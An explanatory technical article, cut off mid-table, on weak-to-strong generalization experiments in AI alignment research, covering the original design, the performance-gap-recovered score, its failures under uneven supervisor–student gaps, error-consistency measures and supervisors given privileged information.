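# Weak-to-strong experiments with uneven gaps between supervisor and student

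## How weak-to-strong experiments work and why their gap is uniform

In a weak-to-strong experiment, researchers train a capable AI model on labels produced by a less capable one, then measure how good the capable model becomes. Researchers at OpenAI introduced the method in December 2023 to simulate a situation they thought could arrive within a decade, in which people have to train AI systems that far surpass them. The less capable model represents the humans and is called the weak supervisor. The more capable model is called the strong student.

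In the usual weak-to-strong experiment, the supervisor is a small language model that does worse than the student on every task. Human supervisors don't fit that description very well. A doctor who checks a medical AI system's advice has read only a tiny fraction of the system's training text, but she has examined the patient. Experiments with an uneven gap give the supervisor some similar advantage along with its deficits. They are variations on the usual experiment, which this section describes first.

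### The problem the experiment stands in for

Developers train today's chat assistants to do what people want largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Human raters judge a model's answers, and training makes the answers they favour more likely. This works as long as the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the weak-to-strong experiment, gives the example of an assistant that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. No reviewer could reliably tell whether the code does what the user wanted or whether it is safe to run, so training on a reviewer's ratings would mean training on the reviewer's mistakes as well.

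One remedy, called scalable oversight, is to strengthen the supervision, for instance by letting raters ask an AI model to point out flaws in the answers they are rating. Another is to leave the supervision weak and look for training methods that make the student generalise well from it anyway. Weak-to-strong experiments test such methods. Ansh, in a post on the forum LessWrong, regards the two remedies as approaches to a single problem and argues that researchers should mix them freely.

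Burns and colleagues reason that a student can outperform the faulty labels it is trained on because a strong pretrained model has little left to learn about the task. If it can generate complicated code, it probably also has some internal representation of whether a piece of code follows the user's instructions, and the labels need only elicit that representation. But training pushes the student to match the labels, errors included, and with unlimited data it should match them perfectly and end up exactly as good as its supervisor. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) cites large studies of distillation (training one model on another's outputs) in which the student's gain collapses past some number of teacher-labelled examples, even when its capacity is far larger than the teacher's. Any gain therefore depends on training that stops well short of perfect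 imitation.

### The design, step by step

For each task, Burns and colleagues went through the following steps.

1. They took a small pretrained language model and trained it further ("fine-tuned" it) on one part of the data, with correct labels. This made the weak supervisor.
2. They had the supervisor label a separate part of the data. Its answers, mistakes included, are the weak labels. On the yes/no tasks these were probabilities, so a hesitant supervisor produced a hesitant label.
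3. They fine-tuned a large pretrained model on the weak labels. This was the strong student.
4. They fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its score is the strong ceiling, an estimate of what the student could do on the task if its teaching were perfect.

They then scored all three models on test items that none of them had trained on, using correct answers.

It may look odd that the weakest model in the experiment is the one that gets correct labels. The reason lies in the part it plays. A person comes to a task with some competence, while a small pretrained model comes with rather little: when Burns and colleagues merely prompted their models on seven of the tasks, without fine-tuning, accuracy was poor at most sizes. Training on correct labels gives the small model a level of skill to supervise with. Ansh states the resulting rule. The model that stands in for a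 human may train on correct labels from the task, and no other model may. If the student saw them too, the experiment would no longer resemble a task on which people cannot supply reliable answers. (The strong ceiling breaks the rule deliberately. It serves only as a yardstick, and for work that no human can evaluate nobody will have that yardstick.)

At the start of step 3, the supervisor has trained on the task and the student hasn't, so the student may do worse than its supervisor at first. This is especially likely for the smaller students, since only the largest models did about as well with five worked examples in a prompt as they did after fine-tuning. Calling the supervisor "weaker" therefore means that it does worse than the strong ceiling, which is how well the student could do after good training.

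The three scores combine into one number, the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's score − supervisor's score) / (strong ceiling − supervisor's score)

A PGR of 0 means that the student did only as well as its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means that it did as well with weak labels as with correct ones. The PGR is negative if the student does worse than the supervisor. In a side experiment on photographs, for example, the supervisor was AlexNet, an old image classifier that put 56.6% of the test pictures in the right category. The student was a simple classifier on top of DINO, a much later vision model that had learned from images without category labels. The student reached 74.9% when trained on correct labels and 64.2% when trained on AlexNet's labels. It therefore made up 7.6 points of the 18.3-point gap, which gives a PGR of about 0.42.

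The same experiment included a smaller DINO student, with a ceiling of 63.7%. It reached 60.7% when trained on AlexNet's labels, for a PGR of about 0.58. Its PGR is higher than the bigger student's, although its accuracy is lower, because it had a smaller gap to close. PGR is a share of a gap, so it is hard to interpret without knowing the gap's size. If the supervisor's accuracy is above the student's ceiling, the denominator is negative and PGR loses its ordinary meaning.

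### Test beds and results

Burns and colleagues used pretrained models from the GPT-4 family, whose pretraining compute spans seven orders of magnitude. Their "GPT-2-level" supervisor is a small model from this family, and they did not use the released GPT-2. They tested three kinds of task.

The broadest test bed was a set of 22 public language datasets, covering ethics, commonsense reasoning, sentiment and other topics. They were converted into yes/no questions with both answers about equally common, so guessing scores about 50%. The plain procedure did well here. Much larger students recovered more than 20% of the gap even when trained by the weakest supervisors, and PGR was often above 50% for the largest students. PGR rose with the size of both the supervisor and the student.

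Results on chess puzzles were less encouraging. The student saw the moves leading up to a position and had to produce the best next move. With the smallest supervisors, PGR was close to zero. It could pass 40% when supervisor and student were close in size, but for any given supervisor it fell as the student grew, which is a bad sign for using the method on more capable systems. Some students with very weak supervisors even did worse on the puzzles than the same model without any fine-tuning.

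The results were poorest on reward modelling, the test bed closest to how developers train assistants. A reward model predicts which of two answers a human rater would prefer, and RLHF then trains the assistant to score well by that prediction. On the data that OpenAI used for ChatGPT's reward models, students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%, even when the difference in compute was fairly small. Additional training on the text of the conversations, without the preferences, added about 10 to 20 percentage points. Stopping training at the best moment brought the figure to 30 or 40%, but this doesn't count as a method because finding that moment required correct labels.

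The headline result at the time came from an extra loss term that rewards the student for confidence in its own answers. On the language tasks, this term raised the median PGR of the largest student under the smallest supervisor from about 25% to nearly 80%. In the announcement that accompanied the paper, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), OpenAI used this result to claim that a GPT-2-level model can draw out most of GPT-4's capabilities, but acknowledged that the technique did not yet work on ChatGPT preference data. Burns and colleagues concluded that plain RLHF will probably scale poorly to superhuman models, and said they could not explain the contrast between the language tasks and reward modelling.

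Those results are for models from 2023, and the basic effect has since been found in open models. EleutherAI, an open-source research group, used a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters to supervise a Llama model with 8 billion and found a positive PGR on all 21 datasets where the models had not already reached near-perfect scores. Most of the refinements they added to the plain procedure made no consistent difference.

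In 2026 Wen, Qiu and colleagues used the same design to test automated research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, they had a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model supervise a newer one with 4 billion. Two of the researchers spent a week tuning four earlier methods by hand and reached a PGR of at most 0.23 on chat preferences. Nine AI agents then reached 0.97 in five days. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the same study, the best of the agents' methods also scored 0.94 on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking code. But when Wen and colleagues tried one of the leading methods on the production model Claude Sonnet 4, the gain was half a point, within the noise. They note that the agents' ideas tend to exploit structure in the particular models and datasets they were given. A PGR near 1 is therefore evidence about one pair of models on one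 task, and may not reflect progress on supervision in general.

### Why the gap is uniform

The gap profile lists the difference in each domain between the strong ceiling and the supervisor's score. The gap is uniform if the supervisor trails by a similar amount in every domain.

Burns and colleagues designed their experiments in a way that makes the gap between supervisor and student close to uniform. All their models share a general architecture and a pretraining dataset, and they differ in how much compute went into them, so the small model has seen nothing in pretraining that the large one hasn't. The supervisor's fine-tuning on the task is the only other thing that could set it apart, and the ceiling model is fine-tuned on correct labels too. The difference in compute alone therefore sets the gap on both the ethics questions and the chess puzzles, so the researchers plot their results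 against it.

Their way of grading difficulty makes the same assumption. For some of the language tasks, they rated each item by the smallest model that answers it correctly and consistently, with all larger models agreeing. This places items and models on a single scale, which is a sensible approximation for models from one family. Ansh gives a reason to doubt it for people. Designing secure cryptography may be just as hard as research on the safety of advanced AI, yet people are much further along with cryptography, perhaps only because they have put more work into it. What humans can check depends on where they have put their effort as well as on how hard the work is, so a single scale doesn't capture it.

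The gap is only roughly uniform. The 22 language datasets differ in how much the larger models gain, and on a few of them larger models do worse even with correct labels. But nobody chose those exceptions or could predict in which domain a given supervisor would keep up with its student. The main results for the language tasks are medians over the datasets, so they don't show the exceptions.

The gap can also be uniform when the two models come from different families. AlexNet and DINO have little in common, and EleutherAI paired a Qwen model with a Llama model. Different pretraining data could in principle leave the small model ahead in some areas, but researchers choose pairs that avoid this. Wen and colleagues' first stated reason for choosing their two models is the substantial performance gap between them. PGR, the standard score, has no useful value without such a gap, so using it further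 encourages researchers to choose supervisors that are behind on everything.

### The disanalogies that the original paper lists

Burns and colleagues were open about the distance between their setup and the real problem, and they describe two remaining disanalogies at length.

They call the first imitation saliency. A future model that has read an enormous amount of human writing will probably be very good at predicting what a human would say. If it is trained on human labels, it may learn to predict the labeller, including the labeller's errors, instead of giving its own best answer. The students in the experiments had no comparable practice in predicting small language models, and the larger students reproduced their supervisors' errors less often than the smaller ones did. To test the effect of easy imitation, the researchers added the weak label to every question, as a remark by someone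 who thinks the answer is correct or incorrect. The student could then match its labels by copying the remark. Average PGR under the plain procedure dropped from around 0.2 to 0.002. This is an extreme case, since no human supervisor's judgement will be printed in the question, but it shows that the favourable results depend on imitation being hard.

The other disanalogy is pretraining leakage. The students' pretraining text was written by people and explicitly contained much of the relevant knowledge. It almost certainly included simple science questions like those in one of the datasets. A superhuman model might acquire its most important abilities without ever seeing anyone use them, and such latent abilities could be harder to bring out with labels. The AlexNet experiment partly addresses this concern, because DINO outperformed its supervisor even though its pretraining included no category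 labels. But that experiment covered only one vision task, the PGR was modest, and the authors call it a proof of concept.

Both points suggest that the experiments are too optimistic, but neither concerns the shape of the gap. The authors come closest to that under imitation saliency, where they remark that today's weak models may make different types of errors than humans will. They also propose checking the results with eight- or nine-year-old children as supervisors, but a third-grader would trail GPT-4 on nearly all of these tests, so the gap would stay about as uniform as before. The authors ask others to identify further disanalogies and fix them. Unevenness is a good candidate, though it's less obvious than with the other two whether leaving it out makes the results too optimistic or too pessimistic. A supervisor who leads in some domains could teach the student things it lacks, but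 she could also be a worse guide in her weak domains than her average suggests.

In an appendix, Burns and colleagues tested whether the distribution of errors matters when their number is fixed. They made several sets of artificial labels with the same error rate as a real weak model, putting the errors on random items, on the longest or shortest questions, or on the items where the ceiling model was least or most confident. PGR varied wildly between the sets. In a simpler trial, a student that could reproduce its supervisor's errors exactly barely improved on it, while a student whose labels were wrong equally often but at random did much better. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion mathematically for students that learn by linear methods. In its two examples, the supervisors have the same average squared error, 5, but the student's error is 3 in one and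 6 in the other, depending on whether the student can represent the supervisors' largest errors. None of these errors follow domains as human expertise does, so the evidence for uneven gaps is indirect, but it does show that two supervisors with equal average accuracy are not necessarily interchangeable.

### What an uneven gap is

An uneven (or jagged) gap is a gap profile that varies widely between domains. In the strict form, the supervisor scores above the strong ceiling in at least one domain. Researchers can create an uneven gap by giving the supervisor privileged information, such as a source document that the student never sees, when it labels an item, or by giving it a tool that the student lacks. They can also train a small model intensively in one field to make a specialist supervisor, which is competent in that field but poor elsewhere, and combine several specialists so that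 each labels what it is good at. Another option is to use people as supervisors. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight* (2022) describes a precedent called sandwiching, in which researchers choose tasks where a model already outperforms typical people but not experts. Non-experts then try to make the model perform reliably, without access to the experts' knowledge until it is time to check the result. People's abilities are already uneven, but the experimenter has to find out where they are strong and weak.

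## Describing and scoring a gap that varies by domain

Before researchers can compare an uneven supervisor with a uniform one, they have to put the gap into numbers. The gap profile does this as a vector, with one entry for each of the K domains:

gap profile = (c₁ − s₁, c₂ − s₂, …, c_K − s_K)

Here c is the strong ceiling in a domain and s is the supervisor's score there. An entry is positive where the supervisor scores below the ceiling and negative where it scores above. Three useful summaries of the vector are its mean, its spread (the standard deviation of the entries) and the number of domains where the supervisor scores above the ceiling.

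Suppose a supervisor scores 90 in medicine, 60 in law and 45 in programming, with the same number of test items in each domain. If the student's strong ceiling is 80 in all three, the gap profile is (−10, 20, 35). The mean gap is 15 points, the spread is about 19, and the supervisor leads in one domain. The matched control is a uniform supervisor with the same average accuracy, so it would score 65 in every domain. Its gap profile is (15, 15, 15), which has the same mean but no spread, and it leads in no domain.

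Models with the same mean score can perform very differently on subsets of the tasks. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) gives an example from reinforcement learning, in which specialist models had nearly identical averages over five levels of difficulty. The best model at each level beat the average of the others by a margin that grew sharply as the tasks got harder.

The spread and the number of leads both depend on how finely the researcher divides up the tasks, so she should fix the division before she sees any results. Noise can also create false leads. With 100 test items, a score of 80% has a standard error of 4 percentage points, and a supervisor exactly as good as the strong ceiling in every domain would appear to lead in about half of them. The researcher should therefore count a lead only if it is larger than chance is likely to produce.

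### How PGR fails

PGR is still the usual score for these experiments. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), for example, uses it unchanged. Suppose that after training on the hypothetical supervisor's labels, the student scores 82 in medicine, 72 in law and 62 in programming.

| | Medicine | Law | Programming | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 90 | 60 | 45 | 65 |
| Strong ceiling | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
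| Gap | −10 | 20 | 35 | 15 |
| Trained student | 82 | 72 | 62 | 72 |
| PGR | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.47 |

The overall PGR is 7/15, or 0.47, which suggests moderate success. Medicine has the highest PGR of any domain, 0.8, even though the student ended up 8 points below its supervisor there. The PGR in medicine, (82 − 90)/(80 − 90), is positive because both differences are negative. Wherever the supervisor leads, a higher PGR means that the student lost more. In medicine, a student that kept all 90 points would have a PGR of 0, and one that dropped to 70 would have a PGR of 2.

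Averaging PGRs across domains preserves this reversal. The three values in the table average 0.63. If the student had kept its 90 points in medicine, with its other scores unchanged, the average would fall to 0.36. The median, which Burns and colleagues report for their language tasks, would fall from 0.60 to 0.49.

Computing PGR from the overall scores avoids the reversal, since the better student then gets 0.64 instead of 0.47. But the overall PGR doesn't show where a student did well. A student that scored 90, 66 and 60 would also have an overall PGR of 0.47, and so would one that scored 72 in every domain, although only the first kept what the supervisor knew about medicine. The overall gap, which is the denominator of PGR, can also be zero. A supervisor with scores of 90, 85 and 65 has the same average as the strong ceiling, even though it leads by 10 points in one domain and trails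 by 15 in another.

### Two ceilings in one number

The strong ceiling can reflect knowledge the student gained from the correct labels as well as knowledge it already had. For example, a student that has never come across a hospital's own treatment rules has no knowledge of them to elicit, but it can learn some of them from a few thousand correct labels about that hospital's patients. Burns and colleagues nevertheless take the ceiling to represent "everything the strong model knows", and *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) likewise describes training on weak labels as bringing out such knowledge without adding entirely new capabilities.

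There are two ceilings. The elicitation ceiling is the score the student reaches when training only brings out what it already knows. The teaching ceiling also includes any gain from what the correct labels teach it. PGR uses the teaching ceiling, usually on the assumption that it equals the elicitation ceiling. The difference may not matter much for a student that knows more than its supervisor about everything. For example, the largest models of Burns and colleagues needed only five worked examples on many tasks, too few to have taught them much. In a domain where the supervisor outperforms the student, the student probably lacks some knowledge, so correct labels can teach it more.

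Suppose that the student's strong ceiling in medicine is 80, of which 72 points come from elicitation and 8 from what it learned from the correct labels. If the student scores 78 after training on weak labels, it must have learned some medicine from the supervisor, because elicitation alone could raise its score only to 72. But 78 is still below the strong ceiling, so comparing the two would wrongly suggest that the student gained nothing from the supervisor's lead.

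A researcher could estimate the elicitation ceiling by training the student on very few correct labels, or on correct labels for items that share no facts with the test. Either method may underestimate the ceiling, since too little training can leave some of the student's knowledge unused. Still, reporting this low estimate alongside the usual ceiling would be more informative than reporting the usual ceiling alone.

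Even the teaching ceiling depends on the training method, so it isn't a limit on what the model can do. *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (2025) defines a score with the same form as PGR, but its ceiling is the performance of the same student trained by reinforcement learning. The paper explicitly allows for weakly supervised students that exceed this ceiling.

### Scores that keep the domains apart

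The simplest remedy is to report the supervisor's score, the student's score and the strong ceiling for every domain. Two more scores then address PGR's flaws.

The advantage retained applies where the supervisor leads:

advantage retained = (student's score − strong ceiling) / (supervisor's score − strong ceiling)

In medicine this is (82 − 80)/(90 − 80), or 0.2. A value of 1 means that the student matched the supervisor, 0 means that it did only as well as it would have if trained on correct labels, and a negative value means that it did worse than that. The formula equals 1 minus the domain's PGR, so the PGR did contain this information, but on a reversed scale.

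The damage done is the number of points by which the student falls below its own score before training, so measuring it also requires testing the student before training. If the invented student started with 70 in every domain, it gained 12 points in medicine and 2 in law but lost 8 in programming. Anyone who wanted to use it for programming would have done better not to train it. Its PGR in programming is 0.49, which looks like progress because PGR compares the student with its supervisor, which scored 45. The overall score doesn't show the damage either, since it rose from 70 to 72.

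The starting score is a lenient baseline, because an untrained student may do badly simply from lack of practice with the task. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) uses a stricter baseline alongside PGR. Its outperforming ratio is the error of a strong model fine-tuned directly on the limited set of correct labels, divided by the error of the weakly supervised student, with both errors measured above the unavoidable minimum. A ratio below 1 means the strong model does better when trained directly on the correct labels than when trained by the supervisor. This test is sensible for someone who wants a good model, but it fits less well when the experiment stands in for human oversight and the student may not see correct labels.

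The choice of baseline matters because success against one doesn't imply success against another. Li and Cai show this for three baselines: the student's own supervision, the best single supervisor, and the same student trained on correct labels.

### Unevenness inside a domain

A gap profile compares scores, so it can't show whether two models with the same score fail on the same items. Suppose the supervisor and the student trained on correct labels each get 70 out of 100 medical questions right, so the entry in the gap profile is 0. If they miss the same 30 questions, the supervisor has nothing to teach the student. If they miss entirely different questions, the gap varies from question to question, and the supervisor has a good deal to teach because it is right on all 30 that the student misses.

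Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced a measure for this, called error consistency, to compare image classifiers with people. It uses only whether each of the two is right or wrong on each item. The observed agreement, c_obs, is the share of items that both get right or both get wrong. Accurate models agree often by chance: *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) gives the example of two independent observers with 95% accuracy, who agree on 90.5% of items. For two models with accuracies a₁ and a₂, the agreement expected by chance is

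c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

and error consistency is the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that actually occurs:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

A κ of 1 means the two models fail on exactly the same items, 0 means their errors overlap no more than those of independent models would, and a negative κ means they tend to fail on different items. In the medical example, c_exp is 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58. If both models fail on the same 30 items, c_obs is 1 and so is κ. If they have no errors in common, c_obs is 0.40 and κ is −0.18/0.42, or about −0.43.

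Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, adapted the measure to language models. They had two complaints about error consistency. Two models that give different wrong answers count as agreeing, and a model that is barely sure of its answer counts the same as one that is certain. Their version, chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA), has the same overall form but defines both kinds of agreement differently:

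observed agreement = average over items of Σᵢ p₁(i) · p₂(i)

chance agreement = p̄₁p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂) · average over items of 1/(m − 1)

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here p₁(i) and p₂(i) are the probabilities that the two models give to answer option i, p̄₁ and p̄₂ are the average probabilities they give to the correct option, and m is the number of options. The factor 1/(m − 1) is there because two models that pick wrong answers at random rarely pick the same one when there are many options.

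Suppose the 100 medical questions have four options each and both models answer with full confidence. Each model gets 70 right, and both are wrong on 20, so both are right on 60. Error consistency is (0.80 − 0.58)/0.42 = 0.52, whichever wrong answers they chose. For CAPA, the chance agreement is 0.49 + 0.09/3 = 0.52. If the models chose the same wrong answer all 20 times, CAPA is 0.58. If they never did, the observed agreement is only 0.60 and CAPA drops to 0.17. Yes/no questions have only one wrong answer, so CAPA without the probabilities is identical to error consistency. The probabilities still matter in close cases. If one model gives the right answer a probability of 0.51 and the other gives it 0.49, the item counts as complete disagreement under error consistency, while CAPA's observed agreement for it is about 0.5.

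Either measure should be computed separately for each domain. If a supervisor scores 90% in medicine and 50% in law, a student scores the reverse, and their errors are independent within each domain, then κ is 0 in both domains. When the domains are pooled, each model has an accuracy of 70%, the two agree on half of the items, and κ is −0.19. The negative value comes entirely from the difference between the domains, which the gap profile already records.

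An uneven gap makes these measures harder to interpret in another way. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) points out that κ can't be high if the two accuracies are far apart, because the weaker model must then fail on many items that the stronger one gets right. For the invented supervisor and the strong ceiling, the highest possible κ is 0.62 in medicine, 0.55 in law and 0.34 in programming. A κ of 0.3 would therefore be a moderate overlap in medicine and nearly the largest possible one in programming. Klein and colleagues say their points also apply to CAPA. They find that the confidence interval for κ can be about 0.2 wide even with 400 items, so comparing domains requires large test sets. They recommend computing the interval with a bootstrap, which means drawing items at random with replacement, recalculating κ, and repeating this many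 times.

### The union ceiling and the four groups of items

The overlap between the supervisor's and student's errors limits what they could achieve together. The union ceiling is the share of items that at least one of them gets right, when the student is trained on correct labels. In the medical example, where both accuracies are 70%, the ceiling is 70% if the errors coincide, 91% if they are independent and 100% if they are all different. For the three invented domains, it is at least 90% in medicine and 80% in each of the others, for an average of 83%. If the errors were independent, the average would be 93%, but the gap profile would be the same.

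The union ceiling isn't a realistic target. To reach it, the student would have to choose correctly between its own answer and the supervisor's whenever they differ, and the weak labels don't show which is right. Guessing also inflates the ceiling. If a student is 80% accurate on yes/no questions, a supervisor that flips a coin will be right on about half of the student's errors, which raises the union ceiling to 90%. A high union ceiling is therefore only informative if it is higher than the one a guessing supervisor would produce.

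The same comparison sorts the test items into four groups, according to whether the supervisor is right and whether the student trained on correct labels (the ceiling model) is right. Burns and colleagues had already looked at how often the student agrees with its supervisor when the supervisor is right and when it is wrong. Goel and colleagues add the split by the ceiling model and check how well the student trained on weak labels does in each group.

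- If both the supervisor and the ceiling model are right, the student could have the answer from either source.
- If only the ceiling model is right, the student must have resisted the supervisor's errors, so a correct answer points to elicitation.
- If only the supervisor is right, a correct answer suggests that the student learned something from the supervisor that it would not have produced after training on correct labels. This is complementary knowledge.
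- If both are wrong, a correct answer is probably an accident.

Grouping items by which models answer them correctly gives item-level versions of the domain scores. The student's accuracy on items where only the supervisor is right measures how much of the supervisor's advantage it kept. Its error rate on items where only the ceiling model is right measures how much it lost by learning from a faulty supervisor.

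### Complementary knowledge in an ordinary weak-to-strong experiment

Goel and colleagues applied all this to a fairly standard weak-to-strong experiment. They paired each of four weak models (1 to 3 billion parameters) with each of three strong ones (7 to 9 billion), and trained each of the 12 pairs on 15 of the yes/no language tasks that Burns and colleagues had used. Each task had up to 10,000 training items, split at random between supervisor and student. The student trained with the confidence term. For the four groups, the ceiling model learned from correct labels on the supervisor's half, so it had not seen the items the student trained on.

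They dropped PGR because they saw no reason to treat the strong ceiling as an upper bound, since a student that can use the supervisor's complementary knowledge may exceed it. Instead, they measured the student's gain over its starting accuracy. To get the starting accuracy, they trained a classifier head on the strong model.

| Average over 180 runs | Accuracy | Gain over start |
|---|---|---|
| Student at the start | 75.1% | – |
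| Weak supervisor | 79.2% | +4.1 |
| Student trained on weak labels | 82.5% | +7.4 |
| Strong ceiling | 86.3% | +11.2 |
| Union ceiling | 89.2% | +14.1 |

These averages give a PGR of 3.3/7.1, or 0.46. With the union ceiling instead of the strong ceiling, the PGR would be 0.33, so the student had more room to improve than the usual score suggests.

Subtracting the averages from each other also gives the approximate size of the four groups:

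| Who is right | Share of test items | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor and ceiling model | 76% | about 97% |
| Only the ceiling model | 10% | 71.9% |
| Only the supervisor | 3% | 42.2% |
| Neither | 11% | about 12% |

The student's 71.9% accuracy is good evidence for elicitation, since the supervisor was wrong on all of these items. The student was right on 42.2% of the items where only the supervisor was right. Goel and colleagues conclude that complementary knowledge also contributes to the student's gain, but that current training makes poor use of it. On the items the student had trained on, its accuracy was 59% where only the supervisor was right and 56% where only the ceiling model was, whereas on new items it relied on what it already knew.

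But the group where only the supervisor is right contains just 3% of the items, so 42.2% of that group is little more than one percentage point of overall accuracy. The supervisor was right on only about a fifth of the items that the ceiling model got wrong, while random guessing would have been right on half. The two models' errors overlap heavily, as expected when the gap is close to uniform. Goel and colleagues also find that overlap grows as models become more capable. Their experiment shows how to look for complementary knowledge, but its supervisors had very little of it.

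### Would a second training run do as well?

According to Goel and colleagues, the 42.2% can only come from the supervisor, because the ceiling model got all of these items wrong. However, the ceiling model comes from a single training run. A second run on correct labels, with a different random seed (the number that sets the order of the data and other chance details), would produce a model that gets some of these items right without help from the supervisor.

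To gauge the effect of chance, Goel and colleagues retrained their models on a different random half of the data, and 10 to 11% of the predictions flipped. They attribute most of the 12% accuracy on items that neither model got right to such flips. An accuracy of 42.2% looks impressive compared with a flip rate of 11%.

This comparison is misleading because the flip rate is a share of all predictions, while the 42.2% is a share of errors. On a yes/no question, every flip turns a wrong answer into a right one or the reverse. If the two runs are equally accurate, half of the flips go each way, so 5 to 5.5% of all items change from wrong to right. The ceiling model is wrong on 13.7% of items, so a second run would correct roughly 36 to 40% of the first run's errors, not far from 42.2%. The estimate is rough because the flip rate covers weak and strong models together, and the strong ones may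 well flip less often.

Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large with five seeds and recorded how often two runs were both right on the same item. From their averages, one can calculate that a run gets right about 17% of the items another run gets wrong on BoolQ, 27% on SST-2, 33% on WiC and 57% on MultiRC. All four are among the 15 tasks that Goel and colleagues used. RoBERTa-large is an older and much smaller model than the students in Goel and colleagues' experiments, and its accuracy on MultiRC varied a lot from seed to seed, so the 57% is probably unusual.

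Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement*, found that two training runs of an image classifier disagree about as often as a single run is wrong. On a yes/no task, a second run would therefore be right on half of the examples the first gets wrong. But the rule depends on the models' confidence matching their accuracy. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, show that this match can get worse as disagreement grows.

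These rates cover all of a run's errors, whereas the 42.2% covers only errors on items the supervisor got right. Those items are probably easier than the ones both models get wrong, so a second run should do better on them than on errors in general.

The results for individual pairs show some sign of real teaching. On the items that only the supervisor got right, each of the three students did better with Microsoft's phi-2 as supervisor than with any other. The Qwen student, for instance, got 44% right, compared with 35 to 37% under the other three supervisors. Each student also did worse with phi-2 on the items that only the ceiling model got right. This pattern would be expected if students followed phi-2 more closely than other supervisors, in its errors as well as its correct answers. A different seed wouldn't obviously produce it. But the groups contain different items for each supervisor,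 so the comparison isn't exact.

The researchers could test this directly, with little extra compute, by training a second ceiling model with a new seed and scoring it on the items where only the supervisor was right. Only the amount by which the weakly supervised student beats this second model would count as complementary knowledge. Until someone runs this test, the 42.2% is better read as an upper limit on what the supervisor taught, and the true figure could be much smaller.

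### Does dissimilarity cause the gain?

Goel and colleagues' main evidence that complementary knowledge matters is a correlation between the student's gain from training and CAPA, which measures how similar two models' mistakes are. They measured CAPA between the supervisor and the untrained student on separate validation items. The correlation was −0.85, meaning the student gained more on tasks where the two models' mistakes were less similar. When they controlled for the difference in accuracy between supervisor and student, the correlation shrank to −0.35. Similarity alone accounts for 72% of the variance in gain, and for 12% of the variance that the accuracy gap leaves unexplained.

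That drop isn't surprising, because a supervisor far ahead of the untrained student has more to teach, so the student gains more. The same lead also lowers the highest possible similarity, as in the calculation for the three invented domains. Much of the −0.85 may therefore reflect only that students learn more from supervisors who are better than they are. The remaining −0.35 is statistically significant (p < 0.01), but the 180 runs are not independent. Goel and colleagues note that similarity depends mostly on the task and varies little between pairs of models on the same task, so the effective sample size is closer to 15, the number of tasks.

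The paper also excludes three additional weak models from its analysis. These models did worse than the untrained student on some tasks, and the student lost accuracy after learning from them. Their exclusion matters more for uneven gaps than for the paper's own question, because an uneven supervisor is likely to do worse than the untrained student in its weak domains. The published correlation therefore doesn't cover the cases where such a supervisor would make the student worse.

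Goel and colleagues claim only that dissimilarity correlates with the gain. Showing that it causes the gain, they write, would require a way to make a model less similar to another without making it less capable, which they call a challenging open problem. Comparing an uneven supervisor with its matched control comes close to this test, because it changes where the supervisor is right while holding its average accuracy fixed.

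## Supervisors with information or tools the student lacks

The simplest way to put a weak supervisor ahead of its student in some domains is to give it extra material while it labels examples in those domains. The supervisor is a small model that would normally trail the student in every domain. The extra material, called privileged information, can be the source text behind a question, a reference solution, search results or the output of a code runner. The student trains on the supervisor's labels but doesn't see this material during training or testing.

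The design takes few resources and is easy to control. The researcher can switch the supervisor's advantage on and off and knows exactly what it consists of. This is harder when the expertise is stored in the supervisor's weights. But the supervisor's labels can't convey everything it looked up.

### An experiment, step by step

In one possible experiment, the models judge whether proposed answers to questions in mathematics, law and ethics are right. The small supervisor gets a reference solution for each mathematics question and no help with the others.

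1. The researcher fine-tunes the supervisor on correct labels, with the reference solutions in place. A small model may need this practice. Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, found that models below the frontier often struggle to use privileged information until they have learned how.
2. She trains the strong ceiling on correct labels, without reference solutions, and checks that the supervisor really is ahead of it in mathematics.
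3. The supervisor labels a new set of questions. The researcher then deletes the reference solutions and any wording that depends on them.
4. She trains the student on the questions and the weak labels.
5. She trains another copy of the student on labels from the same supervisor working without reference solutions.
6. She tests both students without reference solutions and scores each domain separately.

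Comparing the two students shows the effect of the reference solutions, since everything else is the same. But removing the solutions also lowers the supervisor's average accuracy, so the experiment still needs the matched control to isolate the effect of the unevenness.

Before any training on weak labels, the researcher runs the check in step 2 by scoring the supervisor on held-out mathematics questions with the right reference solution, with no solution, and with the solution to a different problem. Suppose the scores are 92, 60 and 59, and the strong ceiling is 80. The supervisor leads by 12 points, and the lead comes from the content of the solutions. If the unrelated solutions had raised its score to 75, nearly half of the improvement would have come from something else, such as the format of the longer prompt. If the right solutions had raised its score only to 78, the supervisor would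 not lead, and the researcher would need a better aid or a weaker student.

Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026), in *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*, ran a check of this kind on a setup where the teacher and student are the same model, but only the teacher is given the reference solution. They took the model's failed attempts at mathematics problems, cut them off at various points, and let the model continue them with different material in its prompt.

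| Material in the prompt | Model with 1.7 billion parameters | Model with 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | 77% | 67% |
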